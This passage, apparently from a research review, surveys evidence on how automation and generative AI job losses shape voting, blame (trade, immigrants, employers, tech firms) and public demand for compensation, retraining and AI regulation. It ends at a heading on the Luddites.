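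### The radical right in Europe

Anelli and his co-authors studied 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They found that people more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fears about status and exposure to globalisation. Automation therefore seems to have its own effect, although it also interacts with these influences. An earlier working paper by the same team found that exposed people thought worse of their economic situation, were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

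Im, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Losers of Automation'*, had reached a similar result with a simpler method. They scored survey respondents' occupations by their risk of automation and found that workers at risk were more inclined to vote for the radical right, particularly those who were just about managing on their income and so still had something to lose.

In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed individual workers in routine jobs over several years. Those who kept their jobs while their occupation shrank were more drawn to the populist right than those who became unemployed. Kurer attributes this to a fear of losing status. Skilled machinists and office clerks once had a respectable place in the middle of society, and a decline in that position can cause resentment even if they are still paid.

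Economic losses still matter in this account, since an occupation loses status partly because employers no longer need it. Brookings, a US think tank, reviewed the research and listed later studies that support Kurer, but noted that Anelli and his co-authors found status loss insufficient to explain the whole effect. Both results can hold if some voters are reacting to lost income and others to a loss of status they expect. This suggests that a backlash against AI could come from people who still have jobs and so are not counted as displaced workers.

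Many voters, however, gain from new technology. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and compared industries by their investment in computers and software. Workers with moderate or high education earned more as their industries digitalised. They also became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government. Robots and office software may have affected different people. A study of robots alone will mostly cover people who lost out, while a study of the whole workforce will also include a larger group who are content with things as they are.

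### Why welfare did not prevent the turn to the right

Many workers exposed to automation voted for right-wing parties that often oppose higher benefits, even though workers who lose income to machines would seem to have good reason to vote for a party that promises them. In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, Gingrich (2019) found that more generous welfare did not clearly reduce support for populists among exposed workers.

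The help may have been too small or reached too few people, as with Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States. Colantone told Bocconi University that firms adopting robots tend to be successful and could in principle finance redistribution, so there may be money for more help. Unions may also have been too weak to turn economic distress into support for the left. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that he suspected this, but he and his colleagues were still collecting the data to test it at the time. Or perhaps benefits replace only wages, and workers were angry about losing something else.

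The last explanation is the subject of Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, a working paper based on a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, starts from a simple model of the income that would persuade someone to give up a job:

T* = M + (N_work − N_outside) / α

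M is the person's pay, N_work is everything else she gets from the job, such as purpose, company and standing, and N_outside is how much of these she would have without it. Dividing the difference between N_work and N_outside by α, the value she places on an extra unit of money, converts it into cash. If a librarian earns £30,000 a year and values the other benefits she would lose at £6,000 a year, she needs £36,000 a year, or 120% of her pay, to leave willingly. An ordinary unemployment benefit would leave her with less money and would not make up for the other losses.

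Jacobs sorted workers into four profiles by what they said mattered most to them in a job. He then offered each worker a hypothetical guaranteed income to quit, starting at 60% of their current salary and rising in steps to 120%. He also asked how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income.

| Profile | What matters most | Share of classified workers | Refused to quit even at 120% | Would look for paid work or start a business |
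|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contribution to society | 33% | 23% | 46% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 39% |
| Community | Belonging and company | 23% | 17% | 46% |
| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% | 17% | 55% |

One worker in five refused every offer. The share was about the same among low and high earners, and slightly higher in white-collar jobs (21%) than in blue-collar ones (17%). It was 29% in India, where most of the online sample were graduates, and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries.

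Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary but is unlikely to be enough. His figures also support a more optimistic reading. A slight majority of workers would give up their jobs in return for 80% of their salary, and about three-quarters would for 100%. In the model, then, most people would lose nothing overall if the state replaced their whole wage. Few welfare systems come close to guaranteeing that indefinitely, so the benefits in Gingrich's study may have failed because they were too low rather than because money cannot make up for a lost job.

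The status-driven workers also fit the theory of status loss poorly. They would give up their jobs for less than any other group, apparently because many expect to find recognition in another job or their own business. But someone who would happily quit with a guaranteed income may still feel humiliated if they are dismissed and replaced by a machine.

### Fear of AI and political alienation

Jacobs measured fear of AI in two ways, and the results differed. When he asked workers how likely AI was to replace their own job within ten years, their answers had no clear connection with how they intended to vote. Those who felt more at risk did not think the system was more rigged in any of the four profiles, and they took a less negative view of AI's effect on national politics. Many of them seem to have been optimistic about AI. Among workers in the three non-transactional profiles who expected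 AI to replace their job, about half thought it would be good for employment in their industry.

In Britain, the only country where Jacobs asked about this, workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to agree that the economic and political system is rigged to serve the rich and powerful. A rise of one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average answer) in expected harm was associated with a rise of 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations in that belief, depending on the worker profile. But expected harm was not associated with more support for right-wing or populist parties, and among intrinsic and status-driven workers it was associated with less.

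Jacobs also argues that people who value their work for more than money react more strongly to this kind of threat, though the evidence for this is thinner. Their pessimism about AI's effect on national politics did rise more steeply, but that question used the same kind of scale as the one about industry jobs, so a generally gloomy respondent would rate both low. The differences between profiles in the belief that the system is rigged are small enough to be due to chance.

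The survey took place at one point in time, so it can show only correlations. Jacobs acknowledges that people who already distrust politicians may be quicker to expect harm from AI. The quitting question was hypothetical, and the profiles leave out about a quarter of respondents, including everyone without a job. Google DeepMind supported the survey, and a company that sells AI has an interest in how the public understands job losses. However, the conclusion that cash transfers would not be enough is not convenient for such a company.

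### From factory workers to graduates

Generative AI threatens a different group. The robot studies mostly cover factory workers, often men without degrees in industrial regions, and Kurer's studies cover routine workers, including office clerks. AI can also do non-routine work such as drafting, analysis and programming, so the old routine-task scores are a poor guide to who is at risk. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Younger workers were more worried than older ones.

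Some evidence suggests that threatened office workers respond differently. In Britain, white-collar workers who expected AI to replace them leaned further left on economic questions than those who felt secure, while manual workers showed no such pattern. Across the four countries, white-collar workers and workers aged 41 or under who felt threatened were no more likely than others to favour right-wing or populist parties. The party results reflect stated intentions and group radical right-wing parties with other right-wing parties, but they give little reason to expect young professionals to turn to the radical right as the machinists and clerks in the robot studies did.

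Where graduates live and what they have already achieved may also affect how they vote. They tend to live in cities where the radical right is weak and left-wing parties are well placed to compete for their votes. Kurer's workers had a position to defend, while graduates who cannot find a first job have only the expectation of one. Their disappointment can make them angry, but they are less likely than those workers to want a return to an earlier social order in which they had no place.

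AI could also divide people within a single occupation. If firms hire fewer juniors while experienced staff become more productive, the experienced staff may keep voting for mainstream parties, like the contented winners in Gallego, Kurer and Schöll's study. Older people are also more likely to vote. Young people who lose out might then have little influence on elections until employers start dismissing established professionals too, or parents start voting on their children's prospects.

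## Whom people blame when jobs disappear

Workers who lose out to a machine may blame the managers who bought it, the company that built it, the politicians who allowed it, or immigrants who had little to do with it. The remedy they want is likely to depend on whom they blame. Someone who blames her employer may want stronger protection against dismissal, whereas demands to regulate AI laboratories are most likely to come from people who blame AI companies or the governments that don't regulate them.

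Misattribution is a mistake about what caused a job loss, not a judgement about who was responsible. An illustrator whose publisher replaces her with an image generator can reasonably blame the publisher, the generator's maker or the government. She misattributes the loss only if she gets the cause wrong, for example by thinking that a foreign illustrator took her job.

Some people may blame nobody and withdraw from politics. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (2023), Chugunova, Keller and Samila studied turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016. Robots and import competition reduced incomes by similar amounts, but turnout fell only in the counties more exposed to robots. Their survey experiment suggests that this is because people had different beliefs about how effectively government could respond to robots and to imports. Voters had heard many politicians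 promise to limit imports and hardly any promise to limit robots. The fall in turnout is compatible with the finding that robots helped Trump in 2016, because a candidate's share of the vote can rise while fewer people vote.

### How the stated cause changes the remedy

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, tested whether the cause of job losses affects which policies people want. In the summer of 2018 they recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed 5,685 responses. Each person read a short news article about a garment factory with 900 workers. In the control version, the factory announced its plans for the year. In the other versions it faced closure, with the same consequences for the workers but a different cause in each. Respondents then chose whether the federal government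 should do nothing, give the workers financial help, or restrict garment imports.

The table shows the share who chose import restrictions, adjusted for differences between the groups. It leaves out the separate results for people who only leaned towards one candidate.

| Cause given in the article | All respondents | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure (control) | 9% | 7% | 17% |
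| Bad management | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Automation and other new technology | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Falling demand | 15% | 9% | 29% |
| Outsourcing to France | 23% | 14% | 45% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 29% | 16% | 56% |

Respondents who read about a closure caused by automation were five points more likely than the control group to want import restrictions, although imports had not caused the closure. Reading about outsourcing had a much larger effect. Two versions of the outsourcing story differed only in the country they named, France or Cambodia, and support for restrictions differed by six points between them. The news increased demand for protection far more among Trump supporters than among Clinton supporters.

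Unlike the other causes, bad management barely changed support for import restrictions, and it was the only cause that clearly increased support for financial help. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward the managers with a tariff, which helps the employer as well as the workers. If voters blame AI layoffs on greedy or incompetent managers, they may likewise ask for financial help for workers rather than import restrictions.

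The experiment did not offer restricting technology as an option. Respondents who wanted to slow automation had to choose a tariff, financial help or nothing, so the limited options may explain some of the five-point increase. The respondents were also younger and better educated than Americans as a whole. They answered immediately after reading a short article, so the experiment shows how easily a story can change what people ask for, but not how long the change lasts.

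Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, found that public debate in 2018 attributed the loss of American manufacturing jobs mainly to trade. In two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, she varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation. This changed their support for trade, their emotional reaction and their belief that tariffs could bring the jobs back. White Americans also felt a greater sense of national superiority when the cause was trade, even if the story concerned only one lost job. People seem to have taken a loss to foreigners as a threat to the nation, which may explain why it provokes more anger than an equal loss to a machine.

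### Ignorance, prejudice or nationalism

These experiments told people the cause, but outside an experiment workers have to work it out for themselves. Wu (2021) argues in *Misattributed blame* that many get it wrong. She used a 2016 national survey of American voters and scored each worker's occupation from 0 to 1 for the risk that computers could take it over. Her main models cover about 1,800 people and control for factors including education, party, nationalism and the number of immigrants in the district.

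Workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. From the bottom to the top of the risk scale, the odds of a more restrictive answer on immigration rose by 58% (e^0.46 = 1.58), and the odds of stronger opposition to trade rose by 38% (e^0.32 = 1.38). If 45% of workers at no risk wanted less immigration, about 56% of those at the highest risk would. Views on offshoring had no clear relationship with automation risk in the full sample, perhaps because 70% of respondents already wanted the government to discourage offshoring.

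Some of these workers might have had good reason to fear foreign competition, so Wu repeated the analysis for about 1,100 people in jobs that imports barely affect, such as teaching and restaurant service. She found a pattern at least as strong. This check is more convincing for trade than for immigration, because immigrants can compete for some of these jobs, such as waiting tables. She also inferred blame from people's attitudes instead of asking whom they blamed for their difficulties. Her results are consistent with misattribution, but people who knew about the threat from machines could have given the same answers.

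Other research suggests that many people who are hostile to immigrants do know that automation threatens jobs. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was more harmful to workers also had more negative attitudes to immigrants, even after adjustment for political ideology and worries about other threats to jobs, such as offshoring. Further studies linked concern about automation to support for restrictive immigration policy. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz attribute this partly to fear of competition for jobs and resources, and partly to a sense that immigrants threaten the group's values and status.

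In the last of the 12 studies, participants imagined a company that had to cut costs and decided what percentage of different kinds of workers it should dismiss. The company was either restructuring its departments or adopting technology that would automate many tasks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, participants dismissed a larger percentage of immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring. They did this even though they knew that immigrants had not caused the layoffs, so correcting a false belief about the cause would not prevent this kind of scapegoating.

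Wu (2023) offers a related explanation in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*. Surveys over a decade show that Americans like technology even though they worry it will take jobs. Her survey experiment suggests that they therefore try to protect domestic workers through policies against outsiders, which they believe would improve wages and job prospects. A person who reasons this way may understand automation well but prefer to restrict something she does not value.

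Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, also doubt that voters are simply ignorant, because people tend to understand matters that affect their own jobs. They emphasise economic nationalism, the wish for the country to produce more of what it needs. In their model, a citizen can support a policy that blocks the cause of job losses, such as a tariff or a limit on automation, or redistribution that compensates the losers. Getting more of one reduces her need for the other. A nationalist finds a tariff attractive because it protects jobs and also makes the country less dependent on imports. She is less sure about restricting robots made by an American company, because that would protect workers from competition but weaken a successful national industry. Redistribution lets her help the workers without weakening the industry.

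To test the model, researchers showed Americans a realistic article about layoffs at a car factory. In its four versions, the layoffs resulted from American automation, foreign automation, moving the jobs to another US state, or moving them abroad. Respondents then rated their support for redistribution and for a policy that would block the change.

Respondents favored redistribution more when machines from an American firm replaced workers than when the jobs moved abroad. When the machines came from a foreign firm, respondents put less weight on redistribution and more on restriction. They put more weight on redistribution when the jobs moved to another state instead of another country. Their preferences therefore depended on whether the replacement was foreign as well as whether it was a machine or a person.

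Politicians have an incentive to follow these preferences. Chaudoin and Mangini note that by April 2020, Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29. His supporters could agree on limiting imports but would have disagreed about limiting American technology.

### Why the studies disagree

Better information may do little to correct misattribution. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports three experiments in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang raised people's awareness of automation at work. This neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption. Mutz, by contrast, could change support for trade by changing the cause given for job losses.

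The two results may be compatible, because stories about trade may increase hostility to foreigners more easily than stories about automation reduce it. Mutz compared trade with automation, and the whole difference could come from trade stories making people more hostile to trade. Zhang was trying to make people less hostile by telling them about automation. The factory experiment supports this interpretation, since outsourcing greatly increased demand for import restrictions while automation did not reduce it below the level in the control group.

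Findings also appear to conflict on what people want after automation. Di Tella and Rodrik found more support for tariffs, whereas Chaudoin and Mangini found a shift towards redistribution. However, the car factory experiment offered respondents limits on automation as well as redistribution, and it mainly compared automation with offshoring rather than with a factory that had no layoffs. The garment factory experiment gives a similar result when automation is compared with offshoring. Its outsourcing stories reduced support for financial help, while its automation story raised it slightly, though not by a clearly significant amount.

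The link between automation and prejudice is less settled. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced* (2020), an article in *American Psychologist*, suggests that automation need not set groups of people against each other, because people who see robots as outsiders may start to see other humans as more alike. The layoff study put people in a situation where workers competed for a limited number of jobs, which could have encouraged participants to favour their own group. Whether automation unites or divides workers might depend on whether they are bargaining with an employer or expecting only some of them to keep their jobs.

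Together, the experiments give good evidence that the stated cause of a job loss affects what people want the government to do. The evidence that threatened workers blame foreigners out of ignorance is weaker. Some may be mistaken about the cause, but others seem to understand it and still favour restrictions on foreigners because they like technology, dislike immigrants or want to protect a national industry.

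### Blame for AI job losses in 2025 and 2026

Most of this research concerns factories and robots, so it can only suggest how people will react to AI. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, directly compares attitudes to AI and globalisation. It uses a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a choice at once to measure how much each matters, with 6,000 respondents. Both AI and globalisation promise new jobs and lower prices but displace workers, and the researchers argue that attitudes to the two have common foundations. AI could therefore provoke a backlash similar to the one against globalisation. But we cannot infer whom people would blame for AI's harms from whether they think its benefits outweigh them.

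There is little direct evidence on whom people blame for AI job losses, because researchers often ask people whether they fear for their jobs but seldom ask whom they would hold responsible. The closest evidence is Jacobs's finding that British workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more likely to call the system rigged, but no more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. This suggests that they resent elites more than foreigners, although the survey had no question about who was to blame for the damage.

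Some politicians have blamed technology companies and their owners. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, led by Bernie Sanders, published a report that accused "Big Tech oligarchs" of waging war on workers. It warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. That figure is speculative, and Sanders was blaming the owners of a domestic industry for job losses that had mostly not happened yet.

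Others have blamed visa holders and offshoring. The nationalists in Trump's coalition largely lost the H-1B dispute of December 2024 but won a partial victory in September 2025, when Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. In his proclamation, he cited high unemployment among recent computer science graduates and companies that had dismissed Americans while hiring foreign specialists. The same month, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a 25% tax on American companies' payments for outsourced work, and he also mentioned graduates struggling to find jobs.

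It is hard to say how much of this is scapegoating. Computer science graduates are entering one of the occupations most exposed to AI, so politicians who blame visas or offshoring for their difficulties may be distracting them from part of the cause. But economists disagree about how much AI has contributed, and some firms may have preferred cheaper foreign workers. Opposition to H-1B visas and offshoring is also much older than generative AI. These measures show that politicians can blame foreign labor for young programmers' problems, but not that AI job losses increased the demand for such explanations.

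There is even less sign that Americans blame China for jobs lost to AI. They discuss China mainly as a rival in developing the technology, whereas in the debate about trade it was where the jobs had gone. That could change if American employers began to replace staff with Chinese models. Chaudoin and Mangini predicted in 2021 that an influx of foreign automation technology would lead nationalists to demand more limits on automation, including domestic automation.

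### What makes correct blame more likely

Workers are more likely to attribute layoffs to AI when their employer does, and the Challenger tally suggests that many American employers now do. These announcements resemble the articles in the experiments, which changed people's demands by stating a cause. But if a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, its former employees may turn against AI even though it had little to do with their dismissal.

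A visible and wealthy domestic industry also gives people someone to blame. Few voters in 2016 could have named a maker of industrial robots, but the leaders of AI companies are famous, and some publicly predict that their products will eliminate jobs. A politician can blame them without explaining a complicated economic process or persuading voters that the companies are important. Unions can do the same in a workplace by naming the software and the manager who introduced it.

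National pride may weaken this effect in the United States. Voters who see AI companies as a source of American strength may hesitate to restrict them, just as the nationalists in Chaudoin and Mangini's model hesitate to restrict American robots. They could support compensation instead, or look for a foreign target. Large technology companies also employ many H-1B workers, so a campaign against these companies can easily turn against their foreign staff.

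Graduates who can't find work are the least able to tell what to blame, because they can only guess why nobody hired them. Even an employer may not know whether it would have hired them without AI. They may never see the software that does the work they hoped to do, but they can see that the company still hires from abroad, so they may blame foreign workers.

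## What worried people ask governments to do about AI

People who fear losing their jobs to AI could ask the government for compensation, retraining, restrictions on AI at work or safety rules on frontier AI. The experiments on blame varied the cause of a job loss, while other studies test whether worry itself increases support for each of these remedies. The results differ by remedy.

Worry about losing work to AI is common. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. If workers were right on average, one in five would lose their job to it in that time, far more than payroll records suggest.

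### Slowing technology or paying for the losses

A Spanish survey allows a direct comparison of support for restricting technology and support for compensation. In late 2018, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues asked 3,100 people in the workforce whether the government should "accelerate the pace at which new technologies are incorporated in workplaces" or slow it down (*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, 2022). They also asked about spending more on unemployment benefits "if it means raising taxes", and about expanding public services and social benefits "even if more taxes have to be paid".

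To measure concern, they asked roughly 1,000 of these people whether technological change would help or harm their own job opportunities over the next five years. The table compares the most concerned workers with the least concerned, after adjusting for age, education, income, occupation and other differences. Support for each policy is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Difference in support, most minus least concerned | Standard error |
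|---|---|---|
| Slow the adoption of technology at work | +0.28 | 0.03 |
| Raise spending on unemployment benefits | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Expand public services and social benefits | −0.06 | 0.03 |

The difference of 0.28 is slightly more than one step on the five-point answer scale, such as from leaving the pace alone to slowing it somewhat. The other two differences are small and could be due to chance. Concerned workers wanted the government to hold back the technology, but they were no keener than others on compensation.

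An experiment within the survey suggests that worry at least partly caused the support for slowing technology. Before the policy questions, a random third of respondents answered questions about technology at work, including the jobs it destroys and the jobs it creates. The others answered questions about trade or the environment, or no extra questions. The technology questions increased support for slowing technology among people who were predicted to be pessimistic about it by a statistical model using characteristics such as age, education and political views. The questions did not make these people want more generous benefits.

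However, both questions on compensation mentioned higher taxes, while the question on slowing technology mentioned no downside, so some worried workers may have been rejecting the taxes rather than the help. Restriction also had little support among respondents whom the survey had not prompted to think about any threat; fewer than 5% wanted the government to slow adoption, while 66% wanted it to speed adoption up.

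*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that people who see AI as a threat to consumers and workers tend to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing their most frequent work task. The videos increased support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

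The evidence on compensation is not fully consistent. Many political scientists expect people who feel at risk of losing their jobs to demand more generous benefits as insurance. University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) calls this the risk-insurance model. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested the model on 1,041 working-age British adults by having some of them use generative AI. Those who used it did not feel more at risk and came to view the technology more favorably, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Fear for their own jobs therefore does not explain the change. They may have been thinking of other people's jobs, or they may have concluded that such a productive technology could pay for more help.

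*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preprint on Western Europe, argues that contact with AI could reduce demand for redistribution. Workers in highly exposed jobs often expect AI to raise their earnings, which gives them less reason to want it. Exposure to AI is therefore a poor proxy for worry about AI when predicting what people will ask governments to do.

People also care what form the help takes. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, describes an American survey in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Respondents preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income, and a plurality thought every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems. The preference for guaranteed jobs is consistent with Jacobs's finding that a fifth of workers would not give up their job for any income he offered.

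### Why worry seldom changes views on policy

Retraining is popular whether or not people are afraid. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) had about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States read about a firm introducing new technology. Some read only about lost jobs and wages. Others read, either in general terms or with specific figures, that the firm would also create jobs and might cut its prices.

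Participants who read about the benefits as well as the drawbacks thought the firm's decision was fairer. Price cuts of 20% to 50% had the largest effect on this judgement. But the information did not visibly change which policies people wanted. Every group preferred retraining to every other option, including a basic income, a job guarantee and a tax on automation. Restrictions on trade and skilled immigration were the least popular.

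All these participants read about automation in some form, so the study cannot show whether hearing about automation changes what people want. Zhang's three experiments tested this, and support for retraining did not rise in those either, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

Zhang later tried a more alarming message with the political scientist Anil Menon. They told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). The survey took place in March 2024, about two years before the nearest date (ScienceBlog, *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*). Shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining (UC Merced, 2025).

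These results may be weak partly because people react in opposite ways. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effects on jobs. The information reduced their concern, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. If support for a programme rises by six points in one half of a sample and falls by six points in the other, the average stays the same even though many people have changed their minds.

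People may also doubt that the remedy would work. A translator who expects software to replace her within two years may not believe that a government course would lead to another job. Views on taxes and welfare usually predate views on AI and often follow party loyalty, so a short article is unlikely to change them. Gallego and colleagues suggest that one reason workers at risk do not demand compensation may be that few politicians link it to automation.

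People can also easily assume that general warnings apply to somebody else. The videos in the 2025 experiment probably had more effect because they showed a machine doing the viewer's own work. If so, people's demands may change when AI tools arrive at their own workplace, even if years of forecasts have had little effect.

### From fear for jobs to rules on AI

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested whether news about technology's effects on jobs increases support for regulating AI. Participants read about effects on routine work, effects on white-collar work, or an unrelated topic. The average effect was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, especially when it concerned their own type of work.

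More voters may respond this way as AI becomes familiar, although people who already know a lot about technology probably differ from others in many ways. It is also unclear whether people worried about job losses would favour rules on using AI at work or rules on developing it.

Battiston and colleagues found a similar lack of direction in a larger experiment. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about jobs and working conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

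The pattern was much less clear, however, when respondents chose among specific policies. Support for redistribution, education and constraints on large technology companies each rose slightly after any of the statements, including the optimistic one. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, but it suggests that fear for jobs can make people want government action without leading them to favor a particular policy. Politicians would then have considerable freedom to choose which policies to pursue.

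Opinion polls show much stronger support for safety rules than for any ban, though the organisations behind them often take a side in the debate. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. "Mandatory safety and security standards" were the most popular choice whenever they were offered (AIPI, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join (AIPI, *AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026), so the stated margin of error of 4.2 points probably understates the uncertainty.

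The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that about three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, similar to the oversight of medicines. A majority also opposed developing human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable, which comes close to supporting a pause.

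*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland, 2025) reports a survey that is a harder test of support for regulation because it also covered the case against it. Respondents were receptive to the argument that rules could harm innovation, but majorities of both Republicans and Democrats still favoured all five regulatory proposals. *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (Axios, 2026) describes a poll by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, in which people wanted stronger oversight but were divided on how far it should go. In the same poll, 40% were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both.

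Some of this agreement probably reflects how easy it is to approve of a rule in a survey. In *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), which covered 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York, majorities supported 17 of the 18 proposals. Such results say little about which rules people would choose if they could have only a few. People also distrust some of those who propose the rules. The polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults in June 2026 about the motives behind regulations that AI companies had proposed:

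| View of the companies' proposals | Share |
|---|---|
| "primarily designed to benefit the companies" | 43.3% |
| Not sure, or not enough information | 32.8% |
| Public interest and self-interest equally | 14.8% |
| "primarily designed to protect the public" | 9.1% |

Verasight's self-funded survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), suggests that a safety rule could lose public support if voters saw it as the industry's idea. But a third of respondents had no view, so opinion on this could still change a lot.

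People also care less about AI regulation than their agreement with it suggests. In the experiment with politicians' statements, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% actually signed one on Change.org. Just over half of these signers chose a balanced petition, which called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement reduced people's willingness to sign by about three percentage points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI. AI was also absent from Gallup's list of voters' most important issues when McGuire wrote, which is further evidence of its low salience, or importance to voters.

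Fear for jobs may also be becoming more partisan. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found no clear difference through 2025 in how likely the two parties' supporters thought displacement was, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. Safety rules have support in both parties, and advocates could lose some of that bipartisan support if they justify the rules mainly by job losses.

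### Does concern about jobs crowd out concern about catastrophe?

Critics of AI safety campaigns often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. People who worry mainly about catastrophe fear that a debate about jobs will crowd out their concern. Both groups assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' argument in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were. The immediate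 harms included job losses, bias and misinformation.

Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points, but the increase in the third was smaller and could be due to chance.

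The best evidence that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where participants who had read about it rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment showed no such reduction. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe, but rated the two about equally serious if they happened.

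These results are good evidence that a few headlines about catastrophe don't make people forget about jobs, but they are less informative about whether talk of jobs makes people forget about catastrophe. The experiments could have tested this, because one group read only about immediate harms. The article charts that group's ratings but doesn't estimate how the headlines changed concern about catastrophe. Even that estimate would not isolate the effect of reading about jobs, since the headlines covered other harms too.

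In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners emphasise nearby harms, such as disruption to employment and damage to mental health, while warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation. People who would ignore a warning about human extinction may therefore join a campaign for AI regulation because of job losses, though they may still think a catastrophe is far-fetched.

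Individuals' concerns about AI's different dangers seem more likely to accumulate than to compete, but the evidence comes almost entirely from messages about catastrophe. Institutions may work differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the headline experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A voter can support both retraining and safety tests, but a legislature has limited time and may pass only one AI bill in a session. Leicht's warning that jobs would crowd out safety was about this kind of competition, which surveys of individual voters cannot measure. Retraining would be an obvious choice for that bill, because it is popular and lets politicians respond to job fears without confronting the AI companies.

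## Machine-breaking, violence and how governments have answered

Workers who could not vote, or whose petitions had failed, sometimes broke machines. The best-documented cases come from early nineteenth-century England. A riot could lead the government to punish the rioters, employers to buy fewer machines for a while, or Parliament to pass reforms years later. These outcomes did not always occur together, and those who benefited from reform were often not the rioters.

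### The Luddites

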